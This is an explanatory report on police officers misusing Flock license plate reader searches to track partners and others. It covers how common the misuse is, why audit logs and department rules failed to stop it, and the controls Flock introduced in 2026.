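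Officers also ran searches as favors. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after making 10 searches for a co-worker who had no access to the system. An officer in Dunwoody, Georgia, lost her job after she allegedly looked up a man a colleague was seeing. The colleague had asked for the search because she was concerned for her own safety.

The motive in that case was sympathetic, but an officer doing a favor may not know why the other person wants the information. Some favors are also plainly dangerous. San Jose fired an officer who had allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser, but the officer faced no criminal charge. Police in Charlotte, North Carolina, arrested an officer for looking up an undercover investigator's vehicle at a drug suspect's request.

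The mildest form of misuse is an officer searching for his own car. In Palos Park, Illinois, the police department took away an officer's access after accusing him of repeatedly searching for his personal vehicles, and a Tift County, Georgia, deputy was demoted for running searches on himself. These searches still break the rule that officers may use the system only for real investigations. They usually don't expose anyone else, but if an officer shares the car with his wife, for example, they also show him where she has driven.

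A lieutenant in Colleton County, South Carolina, allegedly made 2,700 unauthorized searches for himself, fellow deputies and other people he knew.

### Why the tracking is hard to report

A woman can't see an officer following her through Flock, as she might if he followed her in his car. Police departments hold the search logs and have released only some of them. Some of the women who spoke to The Post learned of the searches when an internal-affairs investigator called, and others found out by entering their plates on sites such as Have I Been Flocked. In Stow, Massachusetts, a woman who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive officer found on that site that he had allegedly been searching for her.

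A woman followed by an officer would usually report him to the police, but he has a gun and colleagues who may take his side. Adam Dodge, a former family-law attorney who trains people in digital safety, told The Post that victims fear that nobody will believe them and that the officer will retaliate. "Who do you turn the chief of police in to?" asked Bakely, whose case was worse because the officer ran the department.

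Michael McSherry, an officer in Leechburg, Pennsylvania, sent his wife, Alexandria Griffith, a screenshot of her plate in a system run by a Flock rival. He accused her of lying and wrote, "Plate readers dont lie." Griffith reported him. She says she repeatedly warned his department and the district attorney's office, and that both dismissed her. Within days, she says, he confronted her with a gun in her parents' home, shoved her and their 4-year-old son, and threatened to kill himself. McSherry disputes her account of the confrontation. He pleaded guilty to stalking and official oppression and served about 11 months in jail.

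Tehrangi Chapman, an internal-affairs detective in Milwaukee who helped investigate Ayala, has also been accused of using Flock to monitor someone. In July 2026 prosecutors charged him with misconduct in office over that allegation, and with misusing a GPS device.

Reporting an officer to a different agency seems to work better. Morales's ex-girlfriend took her suspicions to the Appleton police rather than his own department in Menasha, and their investigation led to his conviction. Bakely's complaint made progress only once state agents had it. But a victim has to know that she can do this, and a court order may not stop the searches in the meantime. In Shively, Kentucky, officer Asad Zahir allegedly searched for his child's mother thousands of times although she had a protective order against him. A judge entered a not-guilty plea for him in August, according to WDRB's *Judge enters not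 guilty plea for Shively police officer*.

### What it did to the people tracked

The Post interviewed seven alleged victims. All of them had found out about the tracking and were willing to discuss it, so they aren't representative of everyone an officer has looked up. But their accounts show that the harm went well beyond a loss of privacy.

Several officers used what they learned to frighten or control the women. Jarmarus Brown, an officer in Orange City, Florida, called his girlfriend on FaceTime to show her videos of herself driving, according to a sheriff's office report. An investigator alleged in a report that Brown once grabbed her in her apartment and reminded her that he carried a gun. When she threatened to call the police, he allegedly answered, "The police are already here." He later pleaded no contest to unauthorized use of computers and received five years' probation and a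 $618 fine.

Eva Galperin, the EFF's director of cybersecurity, says an abuser's aim is to seem "omniscient and omnipotent." He doesn't have to watch constantly if the victim believes he could be watching at any moment, so the fear can continue after the searches stop. This fits Bakely's experience, since she was searching her walls for cameras before she had heard of Flock.

One woman said she was scared of seeing a fellow deputy who had searched her plate 16 times in one day, and that she didn't leave her house for a week. He lost his job but had not been charged when she spoke to The Post, and she said the lack of punishment made it harder to move on. A woman in Wisconsin wrote in a petition for a restraining order that she lived in a "constant state of fear and unease" after her ex-boyfriend searched for her plate and her partner's 179 times. Morales's victim told the court in August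 that she still suffered from anxiety and struggled with everyday tasks.

Some women began driving relatives' cars, hoping to avoid the cameras. That may not help much against an officer who knows the family. Steffman searched for the plates of both Bakely and her daughter, and Klein followed his ex-girlfriend's relatives.

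## How common is the misuse?

Nobody knows how many officers have run personal searches. The known cases involve fewer than one in a thousand of Flock's users, but they include only searches that somebody noticed and made public. The published totals also count different things, so they must be reconciled before anyone can calculate a rate.

### What each total counts

The first and narrowest count covers officers who allegedly used plate readers to follow a current partner, a former one or someone they wanted to date. Ingraham (2026), writing for the Institute for Justice, searched news stories and public records and found at least 14 such cases, published on April 27 in *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* repeats that figure. Later that spring the total was at least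 18, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a report by the news site 404 Media.

The Post followed on August 2 with a broader count, based on police and court records, that covered any unauthorized use of a plate reader. It found at least 50 officers, 46 of them Flock users. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer was spying on a partner, a former partner, a former partner's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. The number of such cases among the 50 may be higher, because in other cases the authorities had not said whom the officer looked up.

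The Post's subheading describes the 50 officers as "charged with or accused of" misuse, so the common summary that all 50 "had been charged" is wrong. Some of the men in the article, such as the former Idaho sheriff George Oppedyk, were never charged. Accusations can also be mistaken. ABC15's *Surprise officer cleared of misusing license plate readers* (2026) reports that an investigation in Surprise, Arizona, cleared an officer of misusing plate readers.

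The newspaper's total rose to 69 later in August and to at least 100 police employees by late September. Some of the increase may come from counting "employees" rather than "officers," since "employees" can include dispatchers and analysts. On October 2, *Washington Post Investigation Finds Police Misuse of Flock License Plate Camera Network* (2026), on the site Newsroom America, still gave the older number.

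The institute's database of plate-reader abuse has much higher totals. It listed 197 incidents in early September, and a later version with entries from October listed 279. But the database covers errors and "other misuse" as well as stalking and other personal searches. One entry describes police in Lexington, Kentucky, arriving at an innocent couple's home with guns drawn after a camera misidentified their truck. Another concerns cameras in Bangor, Maine, that kept data for longer than state law allows.

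The entries also differ in size. DeKalb County, Georgia, suspended eight officers, who account for eight entries, while 56 apparent violations in Alexandria, Virginia, share one. Most of those 56 lacked a case number or an adequate explanation, so some may have been real police work with poor paperwork. The institute's count of 279 incidents therefore does not necessarily mean that there were 279 rogue officers, or that the institute found nearly three times as much misuse as The Post. Adding the two totals would count some cases twice, because The Post took some of its cases from the institute.

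The institute's separate list of romantic stalking cases is easier to interpret. It grew from 14 cases in April to about 90 by November. A few of the people on it are civilian employees, and most of the allegations have not been proved in court.

### How many is that per user?

Flock officials told The Post that officers who misuse the technology are a small share of its 140,000 active users. That is correct for the known cases. The table shows what share of those users different numbers of misusers would make up.

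| Users misusing the system | Share of 140,000 | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 46 (Flock cases known on August 2) | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100 (the late-September total) | 0.07% | 1,400 |
| 140 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1,400 | 1% | 100 |

If 99.9% of users behaved properly, 140 would still be misusing the cameras. The late-September total is already not far below that, so the 99.9% figure more or less implies that most of the culprits have been caught.

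These rates are rough. The late-September total probably includes some people who used other companies' systems. The cases also go back several years, and because officers join and leave, more than 140,000 people must have held accounts over that time. Both problems make the rates in the table too high. But if some of the 140,000 work for private customers, who can't search police data, the rate among police is higher than the table shows.

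Atlanta's police department audited all 115,578 Flock searches that its officers had made so far in 2026 and flagged about 79 of them, or 0.07%, according to *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026). That percentage matches one in the table, but it is a share of searches, while the table gives shares of users. Anywhere from one to 79 officers could have made the flagged searches. The city also stressed that a flagged search does not necessarily break any rule.

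Two months later, on November 18, 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) presented the same result more favorably, reporting that 99.93% of the searches were within policy. The department was still investigating the 79 and expected to need up to 60 more days.

Measuring misuse as a percentage of searches can make serious misuse look trivial. The police chief in Braselton, Georgia, searched for his former girlfriend's plate and her daughter's about 600 times. If an Atlanta officer had done the same, those searches would have been about 0.5% of the department's total.

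### Why the true number is probably higher

The Institute for Justice calls its stalking list "almost certainly an undercount." A case can be listed only if someone notices it and it then becomes public. According to the institute, internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the dozens of cases it analyzed. Most came to light because a victim complained to the police, usually about stalking more generally, and a woman who doesn't know that an officer is looking up her car won't complain.

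Reporters have found other cases by asking departments about odd patterns in their search logs. *Washington Post Investigation Finds Police Misuse of Flock License Plate Camera Network* notes that the newspaper's work led departments to discipline two officers. Those two cases might still be missing from the totals if reporters hadn't asked.

Utah had no publicly known case of misuse until November, when KSL, a Salt Lake City news outlet, published a survey of more than 30 law enforcement agencies in the state. Its reporters learned that a Tooele County detective had looked up the estranged husband of a woman he was seeing. Internal investigators already knew about the search, which dated from November 2025, and the state's police standards council had voted to suspend the detective's certification for 18 months. The detective had entered the number of a closed case, so someone glancing through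 the log could easily have mistaken the search for a legitimate one.

Even inside a single department, people disagree about how common the misuse is. Coty Hall, an officer in Niceville, Florida, who lost his job over 192 improper searches, told The Post that "pretty much everybody" there used the system improperly. His chief said that an audit had found "only one individual" out of compliance. Both have an obvious motive for their claims.

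Some accusations will turn out to be false, as the one in Surprise did, and counting them overstates the misuse. But it would take many false accusations to offset the uncounted cases in departments that have never checked for misuse.

### Is misuse increasing?

The institute's list grew from 14 cases to about 90 in seven months, but departments, reporters and victims were all looking harder for misuse, so the growth does not show that officers stalked people six times as often. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes allegations increasing in Georgia as agencies there audited their systems. Deputies were fired after one sheriff's audit, according to CBS News' *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired*.

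Georgia accounts for 21 of the roughly 90 stalking cases on the Institute for Justice's list, while California, with more than three times as many people, accounts for three. This is more likely because Georgia's agencies have been checking for misuse than because its police are worse. Georgia is also one of at least eight states that have made misuse of plate readers a crime, which gives investigators a reason to pursue cases that might otherwise end in a quiet resignation.

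When The Post published its investigation, only about a quarter of agencies had turned on Audit Assistance. Now that Flock requires it, the number of known cases could keep rising even if officers misuse the cameras less.

Some of the increase may still be real, since more departments and officers have gained access to the network. The institute's list isn't enough to determine this, because some of its dates mark when an officer's searches began and others mark when he was arrested or lost his job. To show a trend, someone would need to date the improper searches themselves and divide each year's total by the number of users that year.

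### The "nonissue" argument

David Ulevitch is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock. He told The Post that the 40-odd known Flock cases were "an infinitesimally small number" compared with the hundreds of thousands of officers in the country, and called the matter "truly a nonissue." He also said that without Flock, the officers in those cases would not have been disciplined, charged or fired.

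Ulevitch is right that the known cases involve very few officers, but he compares them with too large a group, which includes officers who have no Flock account to misuse. The bigger problem is that the count of known cases may be incomplete. Some experts told The Post that they suspect many audit logs go unread and that officials would find more cases if they read them. A low count from departments that aren't looking is weak evidence that misuse is rare, and equally weak evidence that personal searches are routine. Critics who call the known cases the tip of an iceberg don't know how many cases remain undiscovered.

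His claim about discipline and Langley's claim that Flock found the abusers are both somewhat persuasive. But if most of the stalking cases came to light through victims' complaints, the victims deserve a good part of the credit. Some of the officers who followed people might also have been caught in other ways.

Misuse would still be a problem even if it were rare. If one user in 1,400 is tracking his former wife, the low rate matters little to her. A single account can reach cameras across the country, and an officer can use it to follow several people for years.

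Garrett Langley made a more careful version of the argument in a TED Talk in April. He weighed three recent cases of misuse against the more than one million criminal investigations that Flock says it helped with in a year, and called this "a trade-off that I can make." He at least acknowledged the harm, but it fell on the people whom officers tracked, who had no say in the trade-off. It also isn't clear that much of a trade-off was necessary, since Flock could have required case codes and still helped with the investigations.

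### What random audits would show

Most checks on officers begin with something suspicious, such as a victim's complaint or software flagging repeated searches for one plate or a burst of searches in the middle of the night. This is a sensible way to catch people, but it can't show how common misuse is, because an officer who looks up his ex-wife once a week during his shift may never attract attention.

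To estimate the rate of misuse, an auditor would pick searches at random, including ones that look ordinary, and check each against police records. The auditor would check whether the case existed and was open at the time, whether the plate was connected to it, and whether the officer knew the owner. The share of searches that failed these checks would be an estimate for all searches, and a larger sample would make it more precise. The auditor would need to count missing paperwork separately from personal searches, or the result would be as hard to interpret as Alexandria's 56 violations.

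A random sample of searches would still not show how many officers misuse the system, because officers who search more are more likely to appear in it. Zachary Klein, the Texas officer accused of more than 10,000 improper searches, would be far more likely to appear than an officer who looked up a neighbor once. To estimate the share of officers who misuse the system, the auditor should choose users at random and review all of their searches over, say, a year.

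Suppose outside reviewers did this for 3,000 randomly chosen Flock users. If they found no personal searches, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%, or fewer than 140 people across the network. That would be good evidence for Ulevitch's side. If they found 30 offenders, the best estimate would be 1%, or about 1,400 people, many times the number now known.

Even then, reviewers would miss some misuse. An officer can attach a personal search to a real, open case that the plate could plausibly be part of, or use a colleague's log-in, as prosecutors allege one Indianapolis officer did. Reviewers would catch some of this by interviewing officers and checking who was on duty, but their estimate would probably still be a little low.

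## Why did audit logs and department rules not stop it?

Most police departments forbid officers to use any police database for personal reasons, Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project told The Washington Post. Flock's contracts limit searches to "bona fide investigations" of crime, and its software logged the searches that broke these rules. But many departments did little to check their logs, and officers who typed a word or two as their reason could keep searching for months or years.

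### Recording a search and reviewing it

Flock's system automatically logs every officer's search, but reviewing an entry requires a person to look up the case, check whether the plate is connected to it, and find out whether the officer knows the driver. Flock left this review to its customers. According to an ACLU analysis of audit logs, Senator Ron Wyden accused the company in an October 2025 letter of a "see-no-evil approach" because it didn't proactively audit customers' searches.

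Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told Security Management that the certainty of review deters officers more than the severity of the punishment. He recommends that supervisors compare officers' stated reasons with actual case records and audit searches at random times. He also advises them to closely check searches with no case attached and searches for plates belonging to the officer, a spouse or a former partner, especially outside working hours.

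Almost any such review would have caught Michael Steffman's roughly 600 searches in Braselton, Georgia. A supervisor who sorted the log by plate number would almost certainly have noticed them.

In Orange City, Florida, officer Shadrich King noticed Jarmarus Brown looking at a Flock image of Brown's ex-girlfriend's car. King told him to stop because he could get in trouble, and Brown answered that he knew that and was going to stop, according to a police affidavit quoted in 404 Media's *Cops keep getting arrested for using Flock to stalk people*. Brown evidently understood the rule but doesn't seem to have been very worried that anyone would enforce it.

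### What officers typed as their reasons

According to the EFF, Flock's software for years prompted officers to enter a reason, a case number or both. It could not verify that what they entered was true, and it accepted some meaningless entries.

The Institute for Justice obtained search records from Norfolk, Virginia, while suing the city over its cameras. Three entries, "cj," "stolen" and "inv," accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la," and the institute says nobody noticed.

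The advocacy group DeFlock Joplin requested the police department's logs in Joplin, Missouri. It told the Post that 85% of searches had a one-word reason, such as "suspicious" or "drugs," and that officers had linked fewer than 3% to a criminal case. The EFF examined 11.4 million searches nationwide over six months and found that about 1.6 million, or more than 14%, had only the word "investigation" as the reason.

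Some officers treated the request for a search reason as a joke. *The High Crime of "LMAO"* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026) describes a Goshen Police Department officer who searched data from 82,413 cameras in May 2025 and gave "idk" as the reason. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) reports that others typed "lol" or random characters, and dates such entries from roughly 2023 into 2026.

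When officers enter vague reasons, an honest search and a personal one look the same in the log. A vague entry doesn't prove that a search was improper, since an officer who types "stolen" may well be looking for a stolen car, and few officers will add a case number if nobody makes them. In Milwaukee, Josue Ayala entered "investigation" for all 179 of his personal searches, which would not have stood out because his colleagues used the word so often. IBTimes UK reports that the ACLU of Wisconsin counted more than 1,000 such entries across the department in 2025.

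In December 2025 Flock made officers choose a type of offense from a drop-down menu and made the written reason optional. A screenshot from the company's announcement, which Have I Been Flocked reproduces, includes the option "City Planning/Traffic Analysis." Skylar Thompson, the former Indiana deputy, allegedly gave city planning as his reason for searching for his girlfriend's plate. TechSpot says many officers choose "other." The menu makes entries easier to count, but officers can still choose a false reason.

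Officers also had a growing incentive to be vague about why they ran a search. Reporters had searched released logs for words such as "immigration" and found a Texas search whose listed reason was "had an abortion, search for female." The ACLU argued that such exposure would discourage officers from describing their searches honestly.

That December, a federally funded drug-enforcement program in Houston circulated a safety bulletin recommending that officers keep their reasons for searches "as vague as permissible," with "Investigation" as an example. 404 Media's *Police told to be as vague as permissible* reports that the bulletin followed the outlet's article about departments that had accidentally released details of millions of searches. The program may have wanted to protect officers and real cases, but its advice would also help an officer hide a personal search.

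### Departments that did not check

The departments that disciplined two officers after the Post's reporting had not done basic oversight of their plate readers, and neither had "many others," according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of that reporting. In August, the Atlanta television station WSB-TV reported that departments in Georgia and around the country had only started to audit how their employees used the system.

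Some departments audited their searches, but the audits were too small to find much. Alameda, California, requires its police to check at least ten randomly chosen searches a year. They checked ten of 1,637 searches for 2024 and ten of 10,413 for 2025. The Morning Bun's *Auditing access to "cloud-based" automated license plate readers is hard* (2026), a post on a personal blog, calls this effort "ceremonial," though made in good faith.

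If an Alameda officer had made 100 of the 2025 searches for private reasons, a random sample of ten would have had about a 9% chance of including at least one of them. If he had made 600, as Steffman did, the chance would still have been less than 50%. The auditor would then have had to recognize the sampled search as personal.

Alexandria, Virginia, had found at least 56 apparent violations but still hadn't decided in late October who should review its audits. The police department says state law bars a traditional outside audit (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria police still haven't decided who will review their license plate reader audits*).

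Other departments have become more careful. In November, Atlanta's police announced a monthly audit, refresher training and tighter access controls, 95.5 WSB reports. Police in McDonough, Georgia, reviewed 32 searches that their audit had flagged, concluded that all were legitimate, and added weekly reviews. But the department did not explain why those 32 were flagged, FOX 5 Atlanta's *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals* notes, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the audit was.

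Even a careful department has little control over outsiders who search its cameras. Bluffton, South Carolina, runs civilian audits, uses software to detect anomalies and publishes a transparency portal. None of these measures covers the thousands of outside agencies that can search the town's data, as DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) points out.

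The number of searches alone makes the audit logs impractical to check. Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* estimates that a small Virginia town reviewing the nationwide log would face about 150,000 searches a week. At one minute each, that would take more than 60 full-time employees, who would also have to contact the other departments because a Virginia clerk can't look up a case in Texas.

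### Conflicted reviewers and borrowed log-ins

Where the police chief is also the agency administrator, a warning about the chief's searches would go to the chief. Other senior officers may not help either. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, police chief Justin Egan allegedly used Flock to monitor his ex-wife while she was seeking an order of protection against him, and allegedly told other officers to track her. The Institute for Justice says the deputy chief, Dan Nelson, was also accused of using the cameras to stalk her. Both men resigned. An officer who objected to the searches would have had to report them to someone outside the department.

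Larger departments have internal-affairs units to investigate officers, but an investigator can also abuse the system. Tehrangi Chapman, the Milwaukee detective who helped investigate Ayala, faces a charge over his own alleged misuse of Flock. A separate investigation led to that charge, so Milwaukee had another check, which a town with one detective might lack.

A log can also contain the wrong name. Amber Harpe, a police officer in Savannah, Georgia, gave her username and password to her husband, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent, who ran hundreds of searches for people ICE wanted to find. Savannah doesn't share its Flock data with ICE. This account comes from internal police records described in *Cop Fired for Letting Her ICE Agent Husband Use Her Flock Login* (Torpey, 2026). The husband's searches were apparently for work, but an officer could also use someone else's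 login to hide a personal search, as prosecutors allege Matthew Binford did in Indianapolis.

Some departments left accounts open that they should have closed. Davon Fields, a police officer in Akron, Ohio, kept searching Flock while on leave after fatally shooting a 15-year-old boy, and again while suspended over sexual assault allegations. The city has since fired him, and he is under criminal investigation over the searches. In Jerome County, Idaho, sheriff George Oppedyk kept looking up his wife's car after a prosecutor complained to the state attorney general. His successor told the Post that Oppedyk did so several times a day over the following weeks.

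Andrae Wright left policing in 2021, when he quit his job as an investigator at the sheriff's office in Effingham County, Georgia. He handed in his gun and badge but kept a working Flock log-in. Over the next five years he ran more than 60 searches, repeatedly looking for a vanity plate bearing his wife's middle name. Police arrested him in July 2026, after a tip, and charged him with stalking her.

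The sheriff's office told the Post that it had not regularly audited who had access during that time. *Cops left the force. They kept tracking people* (MacMillan, Harwell and Schaffer, 2026) counts at least 11 cases, as of October 21, in which officials discovered that unauthorized users had accessed Flock databases. Comparing the list of accounts with the payroll would have been a much quicker way to catch someone like Wright than reviewing the reasons for searches.

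### Why the stronger settings were often off

Case numbers and Audit Assistance were both still optional at the start of August 2026, and most departments had not turned on Audit Assistance.

Torin Monahan, who studies surveillance at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, blames Flock's commercial interests. He told the Post that the company doesn't want "any impediments to police adoption" and offers only "a performance of accountability." Langley's explanation was that elected officials should set the rules.

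Some police worry about restrictions. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Fairfax County, Virginia, who advises agencies and technology vendors, said that rules that significantly limit plate readers could "chill the use of them altogether." That concern is reasonable for warrants, which take time to get, but it is a weak argument against requiring case numbers, since an officer investigating a crime will usually have one or can soon get one.

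Departments share the blame, because they could have turned the settings on and written stricter rules. Chuck Wexler, who runs the Police Executive Research Forum, a nonprofit that advises police agencies, said technology often gets ahead of policy, as it had with plate readers. But New Jersey has had standards for them since 2010, and a state official who helps write policies for more than 500 agencies there told the Post he was working on the third revision.

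### How the misuse came to light

Victims exposed many of the cases by complaining to police, and some found their proof on Have I Been Flocked. 404 Media reported that many departments failed to black out license plates when they released their logs under public-records laws, and that H.C. van Pelt compiled the files into the site, a database that anyone could search. Ayala's case began when one of the people he tracked looked up her own plate there.

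The site also reduces privacy because anyone who knows a plate number can check whether police have searched for it, including a suspect who wants to know if he is under investigation. The EFF had similar unredacted records and decided not to publish them, to avoid exposing the people police had searched for.

Reporters have identified officers suspected of misuse by looking for odd patterns in released logs. In Pinellas County, Florida, TCPalm journalists noticed unusual searches in the sheriff's data. Authorities then arrested a deputy, Karl Gwynne, for allegedly searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. In Whiteside County, Illinois, the sheriff's office put a deputy on leave after reporters asked about hundreds of searches for the same plates. A police officer in Vero Beach, Florida, was also put on leave after a news outlet contacted his department.

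Internal audits have caught other officers. An audit in Habersham County, Georgia, found that deputy Jonathan Thomas had used Flock to track someone he was in a relationship with, according to the Institute for Justice. The sheriff's office fired him, and he faces criminal charges. An audit in Lynn, Massachusetts, found "a concerning pattern" in the searches of two officers, who went on administrative leave. Flock said in July 2026 that police in Albany, Georgia, had fired five officers after Audit Assistance flagged signs of misconduct. Croft notes that the firings and arrests in Georgia followed public outcry at local government meetings, so residents deserve some of the credit for the audits.

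Colleagues also sometimes report suspected misuse. In Chesterfield County, Virginia, employees reported concerns about an intelligence investigator's use of Flock, and she was arrested. The institute dates the case to October 2026.

### What Flock removed from the logs

Until December 2025, a department's network audit, which lists other agencies' searches of its cameras, showed who had searched and for which plate. On December 9, Flock emailed customers to say that it was removing officers' names, plates, vehicle descriptions and written reasons from these audits "to protect active investigations and ensure officer safety" (Van Pelt, 2025, *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*). Case numbers stayed at first. The change did not apply to a department's log of its own officers' searches.

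Van Pelt's main objection is that police could no longer tell who was searching data from their own cameras. The change was also hard to reconcile with Flock's earlier promises. In June 2025, Langley wrote that each search and its reason were "preserved permanently in the audit trail of every agency" whose cameras it covered. Flock called the record "tamper-proof" in a blog post that September.

Flock removed names and plates from the audit logs because a published log could tip off a suspect, and enough departments had released unredacted logs that the company couldn't count on them to be careful. It could have redacted only the copies meant for the public, but it also hid the names and plates from police administrators, who then could not see that one officer in another state was searching for the same plate every night.

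The public probably lost more from the change than the police did, since few departments seem to have been reading their network audits. Previously, a nationwide search left the officer's name and the plate in the logs of thousands of agencies, and a release by any one of them could expose him. After the change, a woman who suspected an officer depended much more on records held by his own department.

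Flock's takedown notice against the website described audit logs as "an immediate threat to public safety," van Pelt writes. In *The Platform*, van Pelt also accuses Flock of retroactively replacing officers' identifiers in its public transparency portals with the word "REDACTED" and of blocking visitors who used VPNs, which hide a user's location. Van Pelt further alleges that Cyble, a firm the article describes as affiliated with Flock, filed false abuse reports with the internet company Cloudflare to get the site taken offline. Van Pelt is a party to the dispute, so these accusations need independent support.

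According to Have I Been Flocked's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, a reader who repeatedly downloaded search logs from the portals found that entries changed between downloads. This further complaint is easier to test because anyone can save copies of the files and compare them.

### What the logs made possible

Without logs, investigators could have proved few of these cases. A victim cannot see an officer tracking her on his computer, and her suspicion that he always knows where she is would be easy to dismiss. The log records when and how often an account searched for her plate. Prosecutors could hardly have accused James Heneghan, the Indiana deputy, of more than 6,000 illegal searches without such records.

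Flock holds the search records, so an outside agency can also seek them without relying on the suspect's own department. In the case of Cristian Morales, the Wisconsin officer, the investigator worked for another police force and sought a subpoena for Flock's records.

Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* reports that Flock has said "15 incidents of abuse" surfaced because of its transparency and accountability features. That is believable, but the figure doesn't separate the cases that Flock's software flagged from those that a victim or reporter found.

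In its analysis, the ACLU argues that logging should be standard practice but is not a sufficient check on police. Marci Bakely's case supports both points. Flock's logs already contained the evidence the judge wanted before granting her a restraining order, but she had no way to get it in time.

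## What did Flock change, and how does each control work?

In a post on Flock's website on August 13, 2026, Langley described seven controls on who can search the cameras, what they must enter first and how long the data lasts. Flock is making three of them compulsory by a stated date, including multi-factor authentication, which was already in force. Three others are optional for agencies. The seventh, proactive lockout, would work automatically, but Langley did not say when it would start.

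| Control | Compulsory? | Date Langley gave | Who can override or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Yes, for everyone who logs in | Start of August 2026 | Nobody, as far as Langley said |
| Case codes | Yes, for police searches | End of 2026 | Police, in an emergency, subject to later review |
| Audit Assistance | Yes, for police customers | End of 2026 | Nobody, as far as Langley said |
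| Proactive lockout | Apparently, once it starts | None | The agency administrator, who restores access |
| Seven-day retention | No | August 13, 2026, as the new default | Each agency, within state and local law |
| Evidence Mode | No | "In the coming weeks" | Detectives choose which reads to keep |
| Offense filtering | No | Available "now" | The agency that runs the cameras |

A detective looking for a car that left the scene of a burglary could meet all of these in the course of one case.

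### Logging in and entering a case code

Users must log in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on their phone. This includes the homeowners' associations and businesses that search their own cameras. The rules on case codes and Audit Assistance are narrower. Langley promised misuse detection for "every customer" in a subheading, but the text below it applies the requirement only to law enforcement.

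Before she can search, the detective has to pick an offense type from the drop-down menu that Flock added in December 2025. The menu is based on the FBI's categories for reported crimes, according to Flock Safety's *Policy Pulse*.

She then enters a case code. Officers must enter this code before the search runs, and it comes from the department's records management system, where police keep their case files (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). Since July 2025, departments had been able to require codes from their own officers, The Washington Post reported. But officers from other departments could still search the same cameras without a code if their own departments had left the setting off. Requiring codes from every police customer would cover those officers too.

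Langley called the results from departments that already used codes "promising" but gave no figures. He also did not say that Flock's software would check whether the case exists, is still open or has anything to do with the plate. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* noted that it was unclear what would stop an officer from lying about the reason for a search. As Langley described the rule, the software requires the officer to enter a code, and someone in the department has to check that it is the right one.

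Police can skip the code in an emergency. If someone has just abducted a child, for example, an officer may need to find the car before anyone has opened a case. Flock told CNN that the exception was for "genuine emergencies," according to Duffy, but Langley's post does not define an emergency or mention any need for permission beforehand. The software will flag every emergency search so that the agency administrator can review it afterward.

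The public may never see the codes. When an agency exports its search records for release, it can include officers' written reasons, case numbers, both or neither, according to Flock Safety's announcement of the option. A resident checking whether the new rule is working may therefore get a log without the relevant column.

### Which cameras she can search

The detective can search her own department's cameras, but she also wants to know whether the car passed through neighboring cities. Offense filtering lets each of those cities choose the types of crime for which outside police may search its cameras. In Langley's example, City A lets City B search its cameras in cases involving stolen vehicles, missing people and violent crime, and blocks searches related to immigration enforcement. Burglary isn't on City A's list, so the detective would get nothing from its cameras.

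The setting is optional, and the agency that runs the cameras controls it. The searching officer can't openly override it. The filter presumably relies on the offense type she picked from the menu, since Langley described no other way for the software to identify what she was investigating. If she picked "stolen vehicle" instead, City A's cameras would presumably show her the car.

Flock had tried something similar before. ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) reports that in June 2025 Flock introduced a tool to block searches that state law forbids, such as abortion-related searches of cameras in Illinois. The tool checked the reason an officer typed, but officers soon learned that it accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe." If the new filter relies on the menu, it would at least stop entries like these.

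### How far back she can look

In August, Flock announced a new default of deleting plate reads after seven days, but existing customers keep their current retention periods unless they choose to change them, as Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Will Now Keep Your Car's Photos For 7 Days* points out.

Under the company's evidence policy, agencies can also keep plate reads longer, for up to a year, if an elected official or governing body approves it first, The Washington Post reported on August 13. Our detective's search could therefore return a week of reads from one city and a month of reads from the next.

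Flock would hold about 20 billion plate reads at any one time if every customer kept them for 30 days, and fewer than 5 billion if every customer kept them for seven. The actual total depends on how many existing customers adopt the recommendation, and Flock has not published how many have.

Langley justified the shorter default by writing that "over 90% of searches without a full plate are done within a week." The ACLU quotes a different version from Flock's statement, that roughly 90 percent of *all* searches happen within a week of the data's collection. Officers without a full plate are usually working from a description, often soon after a crime, while those with one may want to see where a car has been all month. Of the officers accused of following people they knew, nearly all already had the plate. If only Langley's version is right, the shorter period could affect full-plate searches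 much more than the ACLU's version suggests.

### Saving reads for a case

Suppose the search finds the car near two other burglaries. With a seven-day retention period, those reads would soon be deleted, but a trial could be a year away. Evidence Mode is meant to let the detective move selected reads to "cold storage," an archive for rarely opened data, where they stay for the investigation.

Evidence Mode can't recover reads that Flock has already deleted, so the detective has to find the relevant reads before their retention period ends. If a witness came forward with the plate number three weeks after the burglary, a department with a seven-day retention period would have nothing left from that night to save.

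Langley said agencies that adopt the seven-day period would get Evidence Mode free, which gives existing customers a small reason to switch. He did not say whether departments that keep the 30-day period could get it, or at what price.

Flock's statements also leave unclear how much data the feature will keep. Langley wrote about detectives preserving "specific" data, which suggests that someone picks out the useful reads. But in the statement the ACLU quotes, Flock said that "when a search is tied to a case number, that data is preserved." Taken literally, this could cover the results of almost every police search from January, because almost all of them will need a case number by then. The ACLU considers the even broader possibility that Flock would keep all the data a search covers, including reads of cars that didn't match. Even if Flock keeps only the matches, a search by description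 could preserve the movements of many drivers who own the same model of car.

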